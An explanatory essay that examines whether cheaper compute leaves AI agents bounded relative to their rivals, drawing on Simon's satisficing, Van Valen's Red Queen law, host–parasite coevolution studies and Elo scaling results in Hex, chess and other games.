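# Red Queen dynamics among AI agents as computing gets cheaper for all of them

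## The argument in four premises and the terms it uses

In Red Queen dynamics, each party must keep improving just to hold its place, because its rivals improve too. Evolutionary biologists first used the name to describe species adapting to one another. Something similar can happen among AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, because the computing that improves one agent also gets cheaper for its competitors. AI safety researchers have reason to care whether such a race restrains the agents.

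Suppose two trading programs deal in the same shares, and both owners double their program's computing power in the same week. Each program can now examine twice as many candidate trades before it has to act, and would earn more than before if tested on last year's prices. But most of the money in this market goes to whichever program spots a mispriced share first, and neither program gets there first more often than before. Both have gained absolute capability, which is what an agent can do on a fixed task or against a fixed opponent. Their relative standing, which is how well each does against its current rivals, has not improved.

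A reassuring argument about AI starts from cases like this one. According to the argument, cheaper compute (the amount of computation an agent can use, in training or while acting) does not loosen the limits that matter, because it is cheaper for every agent, and an agent whose limits stay fixed will keep accepting options that are good enough instead of searching for the best. This conflates two claims. The first is that an agent's limits relative to its rivals stay fixed. The second is that fixed relative limits make an agent less dangerous. Evidence for the first claim is not yet evidence for the second.

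### Why cheaper compute might produce maximizers

A bounded agent is one whose choices fall short of the best possible because it has limited compute, memory or time. Time can limit an agent even when compute is plentiful. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) point out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* that an agent that must respond quickly has less time than it needs to identify the best action, and that acting fast is sometimes better than acting well. Trading programs, for example, face this trade-off constantly.

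The economist Herbert Simon developed the theory of such agents in contrast to the "economic man" of traditional theory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes economic man as knowing the relevant facts, having stable preferences, and being able to calculate which available action reaches the highest attainable point on his preference scale. Such an agent is a maximizer, meaning that it searches for the option that scores highest on its goal. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

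The alternative was the satisficer, an agent that accepts an option once it is good enough. Simon (1996) explains the idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* using the example of a business firm. The textbook firm knows its costs and revenue at every level of output, so it can find the most profitable level with simple calculus. A real firm has to guess how sales vary with price, and it must also choose its products, invent some of them and schedule the factory. Its problem becomes finding an approximate way to calculate a good action, rather than picking the best one. The firm therefore uses aspiration levels, which are standards based on what it expects to be attainable. It accepts an option that meets the standard on every dimension. If no option does, the firm looks for new ones while its standards gradually fall until an option meets them.

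Simon's satisficer accepts what is good enough "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". One can read this as a forecast that if an agent satisfices only because it cannot compute anything better, cheap computation will remove its reason to do so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage in which someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. Strict expected-utility theory requires the bettor to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage meant this as a difficulty for the theory, but it also shows that whether to calculate depends on the price. If the prize is $10, a sensible bettor guesses when the calculation costs $100 and calculates when it costs ten cents. As prices fall, an agent calculates more of what it used to guess,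 until the satisficer behaves much like a maximizer. This is worrying because designers may specify a goal slightly wrongly, the option that scores highest on that goal may be harmful, and a more thorough search is more likely to find it.

A digit of pi, however, does not change when computers improve. A rival trading program does, and the reply rests on that difference.

### The reply, step by step

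1. Rivalry premise: an agent's environment contains other optimizers that work against it.
2. Equal-gain premise: falling compute prices raise the rivals' compute in the same proportion as the agent's own.
3. Ratio premise: an agent's success depends on its compute divided by its rivals' compute, not on the amount itself.
4. Thus, as compute gets cheaper, the agent's relative bound stays fixed while its absolute capability grows.
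5. Satisficing premise: an agent that remains bounded relative to its rivals keeps satisficing.
6. Thus cheaper compute does not turn agents into maximizers.

The relative bound is the gap between an agent's results against its current rivals and what it would get against them with unlimited compute. Write V(c, r) for the result, say the share of contested trades won, of an agent with compute c whose rivals have compute r. Then

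B(c, r) = V(∞, r) − V(c, r)

where V(∞, r) is the result the agent would approach if its own compute grew without limit and its rivals stayed exactly as they are. Take a program that wins 40 contested trades in 100 and would win 95 with unlimited compute, luck deciding the rest. Its relative bound is 55 trades in 100.

The first conclusion now follows. Under the ratio premise, V(c, r) = g(c/r) for some function g that rises with the ratio. Under the equal-gain premise, a fall in prices multiplies both c and r by the same number k. Since g(kc/kr) = g(c/r), the program still wins 40. The limit of 95 is also unchanged, because as the program's compute grows without limit, the ratio tends to infinity and the result approaches 95, whatever compute the rivals have. The bound is therefore 95 − 40 = 55 both before and after the price fall, for any k.

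On a fixed task, such as planning delivery routes on an unchanging map, a program's result is F(c) and its bound is F(∞) − F(c), which does not depend on r. As long as extra compute helps, this bound shrinks, and enough compute brings it arbitrarily close to zero. An agent could therefore come close to perfection on every fixed task it is given and still face the relative bound it started with.

Relative bound can also differ from relative standing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, so their standing is equal. But neither has any relative bound, because unlimited compute would not win either of them an extra game.

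The first conclusion needs all three of its premises. Without rivals, the trading program is in the same position as the route planner. If one owner doubles compute while the other increases it by only half, the ratio rises by a third and the first program's bound shrinks. The ratio premise is the strongest of the three, because it requires that only the ratio matter, at any scale. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, treats capability as performance across a range of work budgets, and notes that one chess engine may play better with little computation while another benefits more from a large budget. If two such engines both double their compute, the ratio between them stays the same, but their score against each other may change. Past computation also makes the ratio harder to measure. Sunehag reports that a neural network trained on the values a chess engine's search assigns to moves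 can play strongly without searching when it picks a move, so comparing only the compute used during the game would give a badly wrong ratio.

The satisficing premise concerns how a program chooses, whereas the relative bound measures its results, and the first three premises do not connect the two. After ten doublings, each trading program examines about a thousand times as many candidate trades as it did at the start, but its relative bound has not changed. Simon's aspiration levels give the premise some support, because if a program's standard is the profit it can expect against its rivals, and that profit has not risen, the standard need not rise either. But the program now has to examine about a thousand times as many trades to meet that standard.

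### Who holds which part

This form of the argument combines claims from different people, most of whom were writing about something else. It most resembles the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed presented at a University of Alberta seminar in March 2023. According to a summary by Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, the hypothesis says that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward), published the hypothesis as a paper in 2024.

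Javed and Sutton think the hypothesis will continue to hold even as compute gets cheaper, because the world becomes more complex as compute grows. A doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives two reasons for this. First, more compute lets us sense the world in finer detail, and finer data are harder to simulate faithfully. According to the thesis, today's smartphone cameras can generate more data in a week than went into training the language model GPT-3. Second, more compute puts more complex agents into the world, and a simulation of the world has to include them. For example, a model of a Go game against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as close to random, but a model of a game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, has to include a model of AlphaZero itself.

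Other agents are among the reasons, and Sutton has since given them more weight. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with both men, he says that the world is massively more complex than any agent, and calls this "obvious because the world contains many other agents". This is weaker than the rivalry premise, because a complicated colleague would be just as hard to simulate as an opponent like AlphaZero, and the *Alberta Plan* has agents communicating and cooperating as well as competing. It is not quite the equal-gain premise either. Other agents grow as compute grows, but the thesis's account includes no claim that they grow in proportion or that success depends on a ratio. Sutton concludes in the interview that agents must never stop learning, because their approximations will always be severe and need tuning to whatever part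 of the world they are in.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts Javed and Sutton's view that the world will stay big with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that neural networks with different training converge, as they grow, on one shared statistical model of reality. The thesis leaves readers to choose between the two, but ends with the prediction that the world will get smaller in the long run. Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from vision and language models, and the images and text these models process don't adapt to beat them, so this evidence seems to matter more for the argument from sensors than for the argument from rivals.

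*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment has a limited size, so an agent can in principle outgrow it, as the route planner outgrows its map. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside the environment, as a finite machine running within an unbounded computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid that can run any program, though each cell's state depends only on the previous states of that cell and its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world has finitely many internal states, so there are behaviours it can never produce, however large it is.

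They then define interactivity using K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. Interactivity is K of the agent's future behaviour minus K of that behaviour given its past. It is high when the agent does complicated things that its past makes predictable. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below one. More capacity raises the limit but never removes it. They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, deeper linear networks sustained more interactivity, while standard nonlinear networks failed to sustain it.

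The agent in this work has no rival, though it resembles the Red Queen in having to keep changing to stay at the same level. In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, and the shifting target is its own behaviour. The theorems would hold for an agent alone in its universe. They support the claim that no amount of compute makes an agent unbounded, but do not show whether the gap between an agent and its competitors grows, shrinks or stays the same.

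*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) offers a looser precedent for the idea behind the ratio premise, that an agent's share matters more than the total. It distinguishes what an outsider would observe during an explosion of computing power from what a participant would experience, and treats the participant's experience as depending on how the virtual society distributes its resources.

Simon's position is the closest to the satisficing premise. He held that optimization in the real world is impossible "with or without computers" because of the world's complexity. The optimizing methods of operations research find a true optimum, but only in a drastically simplified model of the problem, while AI's heuristic search finds merely satisfactory answers in a more realistic model. Simon's account can include rivals, since other people, firms and markets make up a firm's outer environment, but his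 argument for impossibility doesn't depend on rivals buying computers too. He thought the gap between satisfactory and best mattered a great deal, while Milton Friedman thought it was too small to matter much.

Sutton's work supports the argument less neatly. Sutton and colleagues define the problem of AI as maximizing reward with limited computation, possibly in the presence of other agents, which may be rivals. No level of reward is enough for an agent built to that definition. It takes the best action it has found in the time available. One can call that satisficing, but the word then describes how far the agent's search gets, because the agent is still trying to maximize reward.

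## What the Red Queen means in evolutionary biology

The idea of rivals that all improve while none gets ahead comes from "A New Evolutionary Law", a 1973 paper on extinction by the American biologist Leigh Van Valen. It drew on the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen plotted the number of groups surviving to each age on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means that the risk of extinction is the same at every age. The line would flatten if the risk fell as groups aged, and steepen if it rose. Van Valen set out to show that the risk rises with age, as Žliobaitė recounts in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017), but the lines were straight.

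Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the law as

N(t) = N₀e^(−μt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and μ is the extinction rate. Half the species are gone after (ln 2)/μ million years. If μ is 0.1, 100 species shrink to 50 in about seven million years and to 25 in about fourteen. Each of those 25 then runs the same risk as a species that has only just appeared. The rate itself differs between kinds of organism. Van Valen claimed only that it is constant within a group of ecologically similar ones.

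Solé notes that modern mammals are as likely to go extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago, which is odd if evolution makes species better adapted. Van Valen proposed that this happens because much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. When prey become faster or better hidden, their predators need more speed or sharper sight to eat as well as before. Van Valen described this as a zero-sum game in which "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

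Extinction risk measures relative standing, so the law shows at most that standing stays level. It doesn't show that absolute capability grows, because the lines would be just as straight if no species ever improved. Biology's nearest counterpart to the relative bound is a species' lag, which is how far it falls short of the best-adapted form it could take in its present surroundings. Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith modeled the average lag in 1984 and, as Solé reports, showed that species could keep evolving indefinitely without any disturbance from the physical environment.

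### Disputes over the law

Some of the disagreement comes from treating species and larger groups alike. David Raup pointed out in 1975 that if species die out at a constant rate, the survival curves of genera and families should bend. An old genus has often had time to split into many species, and it survives until the last of them is gone. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, therefore tested the law on individual mammal species. The survival curves were close to straight for the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates. Humans and their extinct relatives were an exception. Their extinction risk seemed to rise with the age of the species, but the data are sparse and researchers may have named too many species.

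In other animals, a species' risk of extinction often depends on its age. Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues conclude in *Age-dependent extinction and the neutral theory of biodiversity* that age-dependent extinction is widespread and usually strongest among young species. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (2025), Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues found the same in sharks and rays over the past 145 million years, with species younger than four million years especially vulnerable. But they also list groups with the opposite trend, such as trilobites, and Johnson thinks it is unclear whether there is any general pattern (*Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, 2025). Johnson adds that the Red Queen hypothesis can accommodate a higher risk among young species, since they tend to occupy small areas.

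Old lineages could also be less likely to go extinct without having improved. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) models marine genera that differ in vulnerability but never change. The vulnerable ones die out early, so the old genera that remain are mostly robust. If this is right, an extinction risk that stays flat or falls with age doesn't show whether the organisms improved.

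Biologists also disagree about how much rivals matter compared with climate and geology. Van Valen thought competition between species could drive evolution even if the physical environment stayed the same. In Anthony Barnosky's alternative, the Court Jester model, species rarely evolve or die out except in response to unpredictable changes in the physical environment. Solé suggests Red Queen dynamics may dominate over short periods and physical causes over longer ones.

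Fossils from times of crisis fit this division fairly well. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that a lineage's age had no effect on extinction in calm periods but a strong effect during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, when older lineages died out faster. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that older dinosaur species were at greater risk of extinction in the dinosaurs' last ten million years, but not before then. Likewise, an AI agent can have rivals that aren't the main part of its environment. Its results then depend on more than the rivals' compute.

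### Escalation, chase and fluctuation

Van Valen was writing about extinction, but most biologists now use "Red Queen" more narrowly, for pairs of species that keep adapting to each other. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) describes how the idea changed when it moved from the study of fossils to population genetics. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) sorts cases of mutual adaptation into three processes, which differ in whether absolute capability grows.

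In escalation, both parties evolve along a single scale, and each does better by exceeding the other. Camellias have evolved thicker fruit walls, and the weevils that bore into the fruit have evolved longer snouts. Some newts have evolved stronger poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved more resistance to it. Absolute capability grows in these cases, since a weevil with a longer snout can bore through every fruit wall that a shorter-snouted weevil can, and some thicker ones.

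In a chase, the victim can evolve away from the exploiter in many directions rather than along a single scale, and the exploiter follows. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of lodgepole pines, whose cones vary in shape, and crossbills, whose beaks vary to match. Both keep producing new forms, but a beak that fits the new cones may be worse at opening the old ones. Absolute capability can therefore rise, fall or stay the same.

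Fluctuation depends on a few genes that have to match, as a key fits a lock. Parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, so hosts of a rare type escape infection and multiply. Once that type becomes common, parasites adapt to it too, and another type gains the advantage. Absolute capability does not grow, because the same types keep coming back. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) describes University of Basel research which found that such processes can continue without interruption for many millions of years.

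Only escalation closely matches the argument about AI, in which every agent gets better at fixed tasks while the contest between them stays level. The two seem to differ because the outcome of escalation depends on the difference between the two parties' traits, whereas the ratio premise is about one agent's compute divided by the other's. But they agree if every doubling of compute adds the same amount to an agent's skill, since doubling both rivals' compute then leaves the difference in their skill unchanged.

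### Arms races and unequal stakes

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the standard account of escalation in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, it can become a runaway arms race. Dawkins and Krebs were particularly interested in what gives one side an advantage.

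One of their answers is the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race against a fox dies, while a fox that loses misses only a meal. Slow rabbits therefore leave fewer descendants, but slow foxes often get another chance, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Sometimes the attacker has more at stake. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that a parasite that fails against its host generally dies, while a host that fails is usually only weakened. Prey that are dangerous to eat, such as the poisonous newts, can also raise the stakes for a predator.

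Wadhawan (2013), in *Evolutionary arms races and life*, explains that a predator that depends on one kind of prey is more likely to match that prey's improvements than a predator that hunts several kinds. The generalist is in many arms races at once and may still do well overall even if it falls behind in one of them.

According to Brockhurst and colleagues, an arms race can end in one side's extinction or a standstill, or it can become a cycle in which extreme traits reduce fitness too much and both sides evolve less extreme ones before escalating again. Escalation can also give way to fluctuation. In a laboratory experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity both escalated at first. Resistance then reduced the bacteria's fitness so much that they responded less and less to selection for more of it, and fluctuation replaced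 escalation. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the traits of the same two species fluctuated from the start.

### Water fleas against past and future parasites

Observing two species at a single moment shows only their relative standing. Testing whether either has gained absolute capability requires opponents from other times. A time-shift experiment therefore exposes hosts to parasites from their past, present and future. If parasites have escalated, those from the future should infect a given host best. If the two species have fluctuated, infection should peak with parasites from about the host's own time, because later parasites have already adapted to different hosts.

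Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues did this with a natural population in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). The host was the water flea *Daphnia magna*, and the parasite was *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops water fleas from reproducing. Both leave dormant stages in the mud that can survive for decades. The researchers took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Belgium and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each covering about two to four years. The oldest layer was up to 39 years old.

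They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each layer, and collected parasites by exposing other water fleas to the mud. They then exposed the hatched water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below (the past), the same layer (the present) and the layer above (the future). After 23 days in one experiment and 26 in the other, they checked which of the hatched water fleas had become infected.

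On average, parasites from the past infected 55 per cent of hosts, contemporary parasites 65 per cent, and parasites from the future 57 per cent. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of the 13 layers tested, and better than future ones in 11. Fluctuation should produce this peak. If the parasites had been escalating, the future ones would have infected the largest share of hosts.

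Across both experiments, the effect was only borderline significant (P = 0.05). It was clearer in the first experiment (P = 0.01), which generally used three parasite samples from each layer, and not significant in the second, which used one. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that differences between individual samples obscured the effect in the second experiment. An earlier time-shift study, which covered a single year at another site, had found no sign of co-evolution.

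The thickness of the layers also affects the result, because each may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When Decaestecker and colleagues simulated the contest generation by generation, the most infective parasites came from slightly later than the hosts, since parasites need a little time to adapt to whichever hosts are common. When they averaged the simulation over as many generations as a layer holds, the most infective parasites came from the same time as the hosts, as in the experiment.

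A laboratory study by Papkou and colleagues (2019) found a similar peak using the worm *C. elegans* and a *Bacillus* bacterium. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (2019), the worms did worse against contemporary bacteria than against past or future ones, and the bacteria showed the reverse. In other experiments with *Pseudomonas* and its virus, however, viruses from later in the experiment infected a given population of bacteria better than contemporary viruses did, which indicates escalation.

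Another result from the mud may matter more for the argument about AI. Across all the layers, which covered decades, the share of hosts that contemporary parasites infected showed no net change. But more recent parasites produced more spores in each host and reduced its fertility by more. The harm from a contest can therefore grow even when neither side gains a lasting advantage.

### What carries over to agents that buy compute

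During escalation, absolute capability can rise a long way without either side pulling ahead. This isn't guaranteed, since races between species often end or become lopsided.

The cause of improvement is different, however. In an arms race, each side's adaptation drives the other's. A fall in compute prices comes from outside and reaches all agents, more like a change in climate that affects all species, and an agent with no rivals would get the same discount. Rivalry affects how much of the cheaper compute owners decide to buy. The life-dinner principle probably does apply to that decision, since a firm that lives by trading one kind of share has more reason to buy than a bank that trades it as a sideline. Agents may therefore gain unequally even when they all face the same prices.

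The argument about AI also differs in assuming that compute keeps getting cheaper for all rivals. In *Pseudomonas*, resistance reduced fitness more as the race went on, which ended the escalation. A race in compute can still stall, for example when more compute brings no better result, but the constraint that stopped the bacteria is weaker. Compute can also grow in bigger steps. A rich owner can buy ten times as much at once and get ahead before anyone responds, while species have to wait for useful mutations to arise and spread.

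Extra compute is more general than most biological adaptations. A parasite that adapts to a new host often gets worse at infecting the old one, but a program with twice the compute can still do everything it did before. Retraining the program against new rivals, however, can make it lose old skills, as some experiments in artificial co-evolution show.

Biology also gives a reason to doubt that rivalry will persist. The best examples of Red Queen dynamics are parasites and hosts, which cannot easily avoid each other. Species that merely compete for the same resource tend to evolve apart, as Brockhurst and colleagues note, and this weakens the competition between them. Two trading programs could do the same by specializing in different stocks. Each would then face less competition, and cheaper compute would do more to bring it close to the best possible result.

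None of this supports the satisficing premise. A species has no aspiration level, and keeping pace with its rivals doesn't mean that selection on it has relaxed. Van Valen held in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* that natural selection maximizes the energy a species can expect to have for expansion, but only locally. On this view, rivals can keep pace with each other for millions of years while selection pushes each of them to get as much energy as it can.

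## How the chance of winning depends on rivals' computing power

The ratio premise is that an agent with twice its rival's compute does equally well whether the two have 2 units and 1 unit or 2 million and 1 million. Economists have long studied whether the same is true of money and effort, and computer scientists have tested it for compute in games. The premise holds in several games over a wide range of compute, but it fails when agents play almost perfectly and probably in some open-ended tasks.

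### Ratio or difference

A contest success function is a formula giving each contestant's chance of winning from the resources that all of them commit. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, list advertising, patent races, lawsuits, wars and sport among its uses. The most common version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study competition for political favours. If two agents have compute a and b, the first wins with probability

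p = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here r is an exponent that sets how much a lead in compute raises the chance of winning, and no longer stands for the rivals' compute. When r is close to zero, both sides have a nearly equal chance. When r is 1, an agent with twice its rival's compute wins two thirds of the time, and when r is 3 it wins eight times in nine. As r grows without limit, a win for the side with more compute approaches certainty.

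If both agents get t times as much compute, every term in the formula is multiplied by t^r, and this factor cancels. The odds therefore stay the same for any t, as the ratio premise requires.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead. The logistic difference form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s(b − a)))

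where s sets how much each unit of difference matters. Suppose s is 0.5. An agent with 2 units of compute then beats an agent with 1 unit 62 per cent of the time. If both get ten times as much, the gap grows from 1 unit to 10, and the leader wins more than 99 per cent of the time. The leader's relative bound shrinks from 38 points to less than 1, while the other agent's grows from 62 points to more than 99. Only exactly equal rivals are unaffected, because their difference is zero at any scale.

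Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited idealized battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the losers can retreat to a refuge, or the winners tire and lack information. A side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning under the difference form, but under the ratio form it loses everything to even the smallest opposing force. A trading program with no compute wins no trades, so the ratio form seems the better model of AI agents at that extreme.

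Jia and colleagues note that taking logarithms turns one of the two forms into the other. As with escalation between species, a contest decided by differences in skill therefore fits the ratio premise as long as each doubling of compute adds the same amount of skill.

The premise also holds for some formulas other than Tullock's. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, describe a family of functions that give the same odds when all contestants scale up by the same factor. For two otherwise identical contestants, one of these functions is p = 1/2 + (β/2) ln(a/b), where β is a positive constant and p is limited to the range 0 to 1. As in Tullock's formula, only the ratio a/b matters, but here a large enough lead makes victory certain.

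### Elo ratings and the game of Hex

Programmers usually measure playing strength with Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. They are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare this to picking one winning ticket in a lottery where each player holds as many tickets as it has strength. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so a player rated 400 points above another is ten times as strong and should win 10 of 11 games, counting a draw as half a win.

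Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show how this connects to compute. If a player's rating rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, its strength is a power of its compute, and its chance of winning follows the ratio form. The exponent r is the number of points divided by 400. A straight line on a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore supports the ratio premise, and a bend counts against it. (Elo cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

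Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this line for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the neural network size and training length, and saved 2,800 copies of the models during training. The copies played each other in matches of 1,024 games, with each copy moving first in half of them. Jones took the best rating reached with each amount of training compute.

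The graph had the same shape for every board. Ratings were flat while the models had too little compute to play better than at random, then rose in a straight line until the models played perfectly, where they levelled off. In the rising section, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points, so r is 500/400, or 1.25.

Jones's summary is that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the games. With r at 1.25, doubling compute gives a win rate closer to 70 per cent, and exactly two thirds would require an r of 1. Jones noticed that a simple game also gives two thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has two thirds of all the numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the highest. Jones suggests that a Hex player may in effect have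 a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever finds the better strategy wins, but allows that the match may be a coincidence.

Economists had already derived the same formula in a different way. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for experiments, each experiment yields an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea wins the prize. Each firm's chance of winning follows the ratio form with r equal to 1. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for AI agents. An agent that makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever continuous distribution the scores follow. If r is above 1, an agent therefore gains more from extra compute than it would from more independent attempts.

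These Hex results are about compute used in training. Agents can also use more compute when they choose a move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. That implies roughly 425 points for each tenfold increase in compute during play, or an exponent r of about 1.06, somewhat lower than the exponent for training.

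### Exponents in other games

Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise with 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. The results for both games fell on straight lines with an exponent of 0.55, less than half the figure for Hex. They could not explain the difference. Hex may be a different kind of game, or the design of the networks may matter, since Jones increased both their depth and their width while Neumann and Gros kept the depth constant.

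Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied the history of game programs. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned on about 200. These figures are correlations across different programs, and newer programs also had better algorithms, so some of the gain may have come from the algorithms.

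In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found similar slopes in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave every agent the same levels and counted the agent with the higher score on a level as the winner. The agents could not affect one another, so a ratio rule can evidently describe relative standing without rivalry.

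| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent r | Score with a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Go programs | 246 | 0.62 | 80% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 78% |

The ratio premise can hold with any of these exponents, as long as the exponent stays constant as compute grows. Zheng and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to smaller training runs and predicting the ratings of larger ones. The ratings were within about 45 points of the prediction at ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, but fell about 80 points short in both games at a hundred times. The exponent may be starting to fall at that scale, although they tried only one network size there and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

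### A thousand times more compute for both sides

Suppose one Hex player has ten times the compute of another. With r at 1.25, it is 10^1.25, or about 17.8, times as strong, so it wins 17.8/18.8 of the games, or about 95 per cent. If compute then becomes so cheap that both players have 1,000 times as much, the ratio is still ten to one and the leader still wins 95 per cent. If the game is hard enough that unlimited compute would win every time, the leader's relative bound is 5 points and the other player's is 95, both before and after the increase.

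Against a copy of itself from before the change, however, each player is now about 5,600 times as strong and wins more than 99.9 per cent of games. Even the weaker player has 100 times the compute the leader used to have, and would beat the old leader 99.7 per cent of the time. Games between the two current players would not show this improvement. With the lower exponent from Connect Four, the leader would win 78 per cent of games against the weaker player both before and after the change, and each player would beat its old self 98 per cent of the time.

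Human chess players are in the same position as the old copy. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, and this is true no matter how evenly matched the best chess programs are.

### Where the line bends

In chess, a tenfold lead in computing power seems to help strong programs less than weak ones. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch and rated it in games against the chess engine Stockfish 13. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. Based on these ratings, the version with 1,000 searches should score 94 per cent against the version with 100, but the version with 100,000 should score only 69 per cent against the version with 10,000. Part of this drop may be due to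 the program exploring several lines of play in parallel at the two highest search counts, which saves time but makes it play somewhat worse.

Draws partly explain why extra computing time gives the strongest chess engines a smaller advantage. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 with 16 seconds of computing time scored only 53.4 per cent against the same engine with 8 seconds, and 89 per cent of the games were drawn.

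Liu and colleagues found that the gains from more computing slowed on tasks that have no known best solution, such as scheduling jobs and speeding up code for graphics chips. They gave four agents built on language models, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. They rated the best solution each agent had found at every stage. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is more than independent attempts would gain. At the largest budgets, all four gained fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase across all the tasks combined.

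Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then finds it hard to abandon. In their simple model, each agent picks an approach at random and keeps trying variations on it. They prove that the agent's best score never stops rising, but rises so slowly that having ten times as much compute makes less and less difference. The quality of the first choice therefore matters more and more, until the agent with ten times the compute wins only half the time.

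In that model, cheaper compute eliminates the leader's advantage but doesn't make either agent perfect. An agent with unlimited compute would still beat any rival whose compute stayed fixed, so both relative bounds approach 50 points instead of zero, the leader's from below and the other agent's from above.

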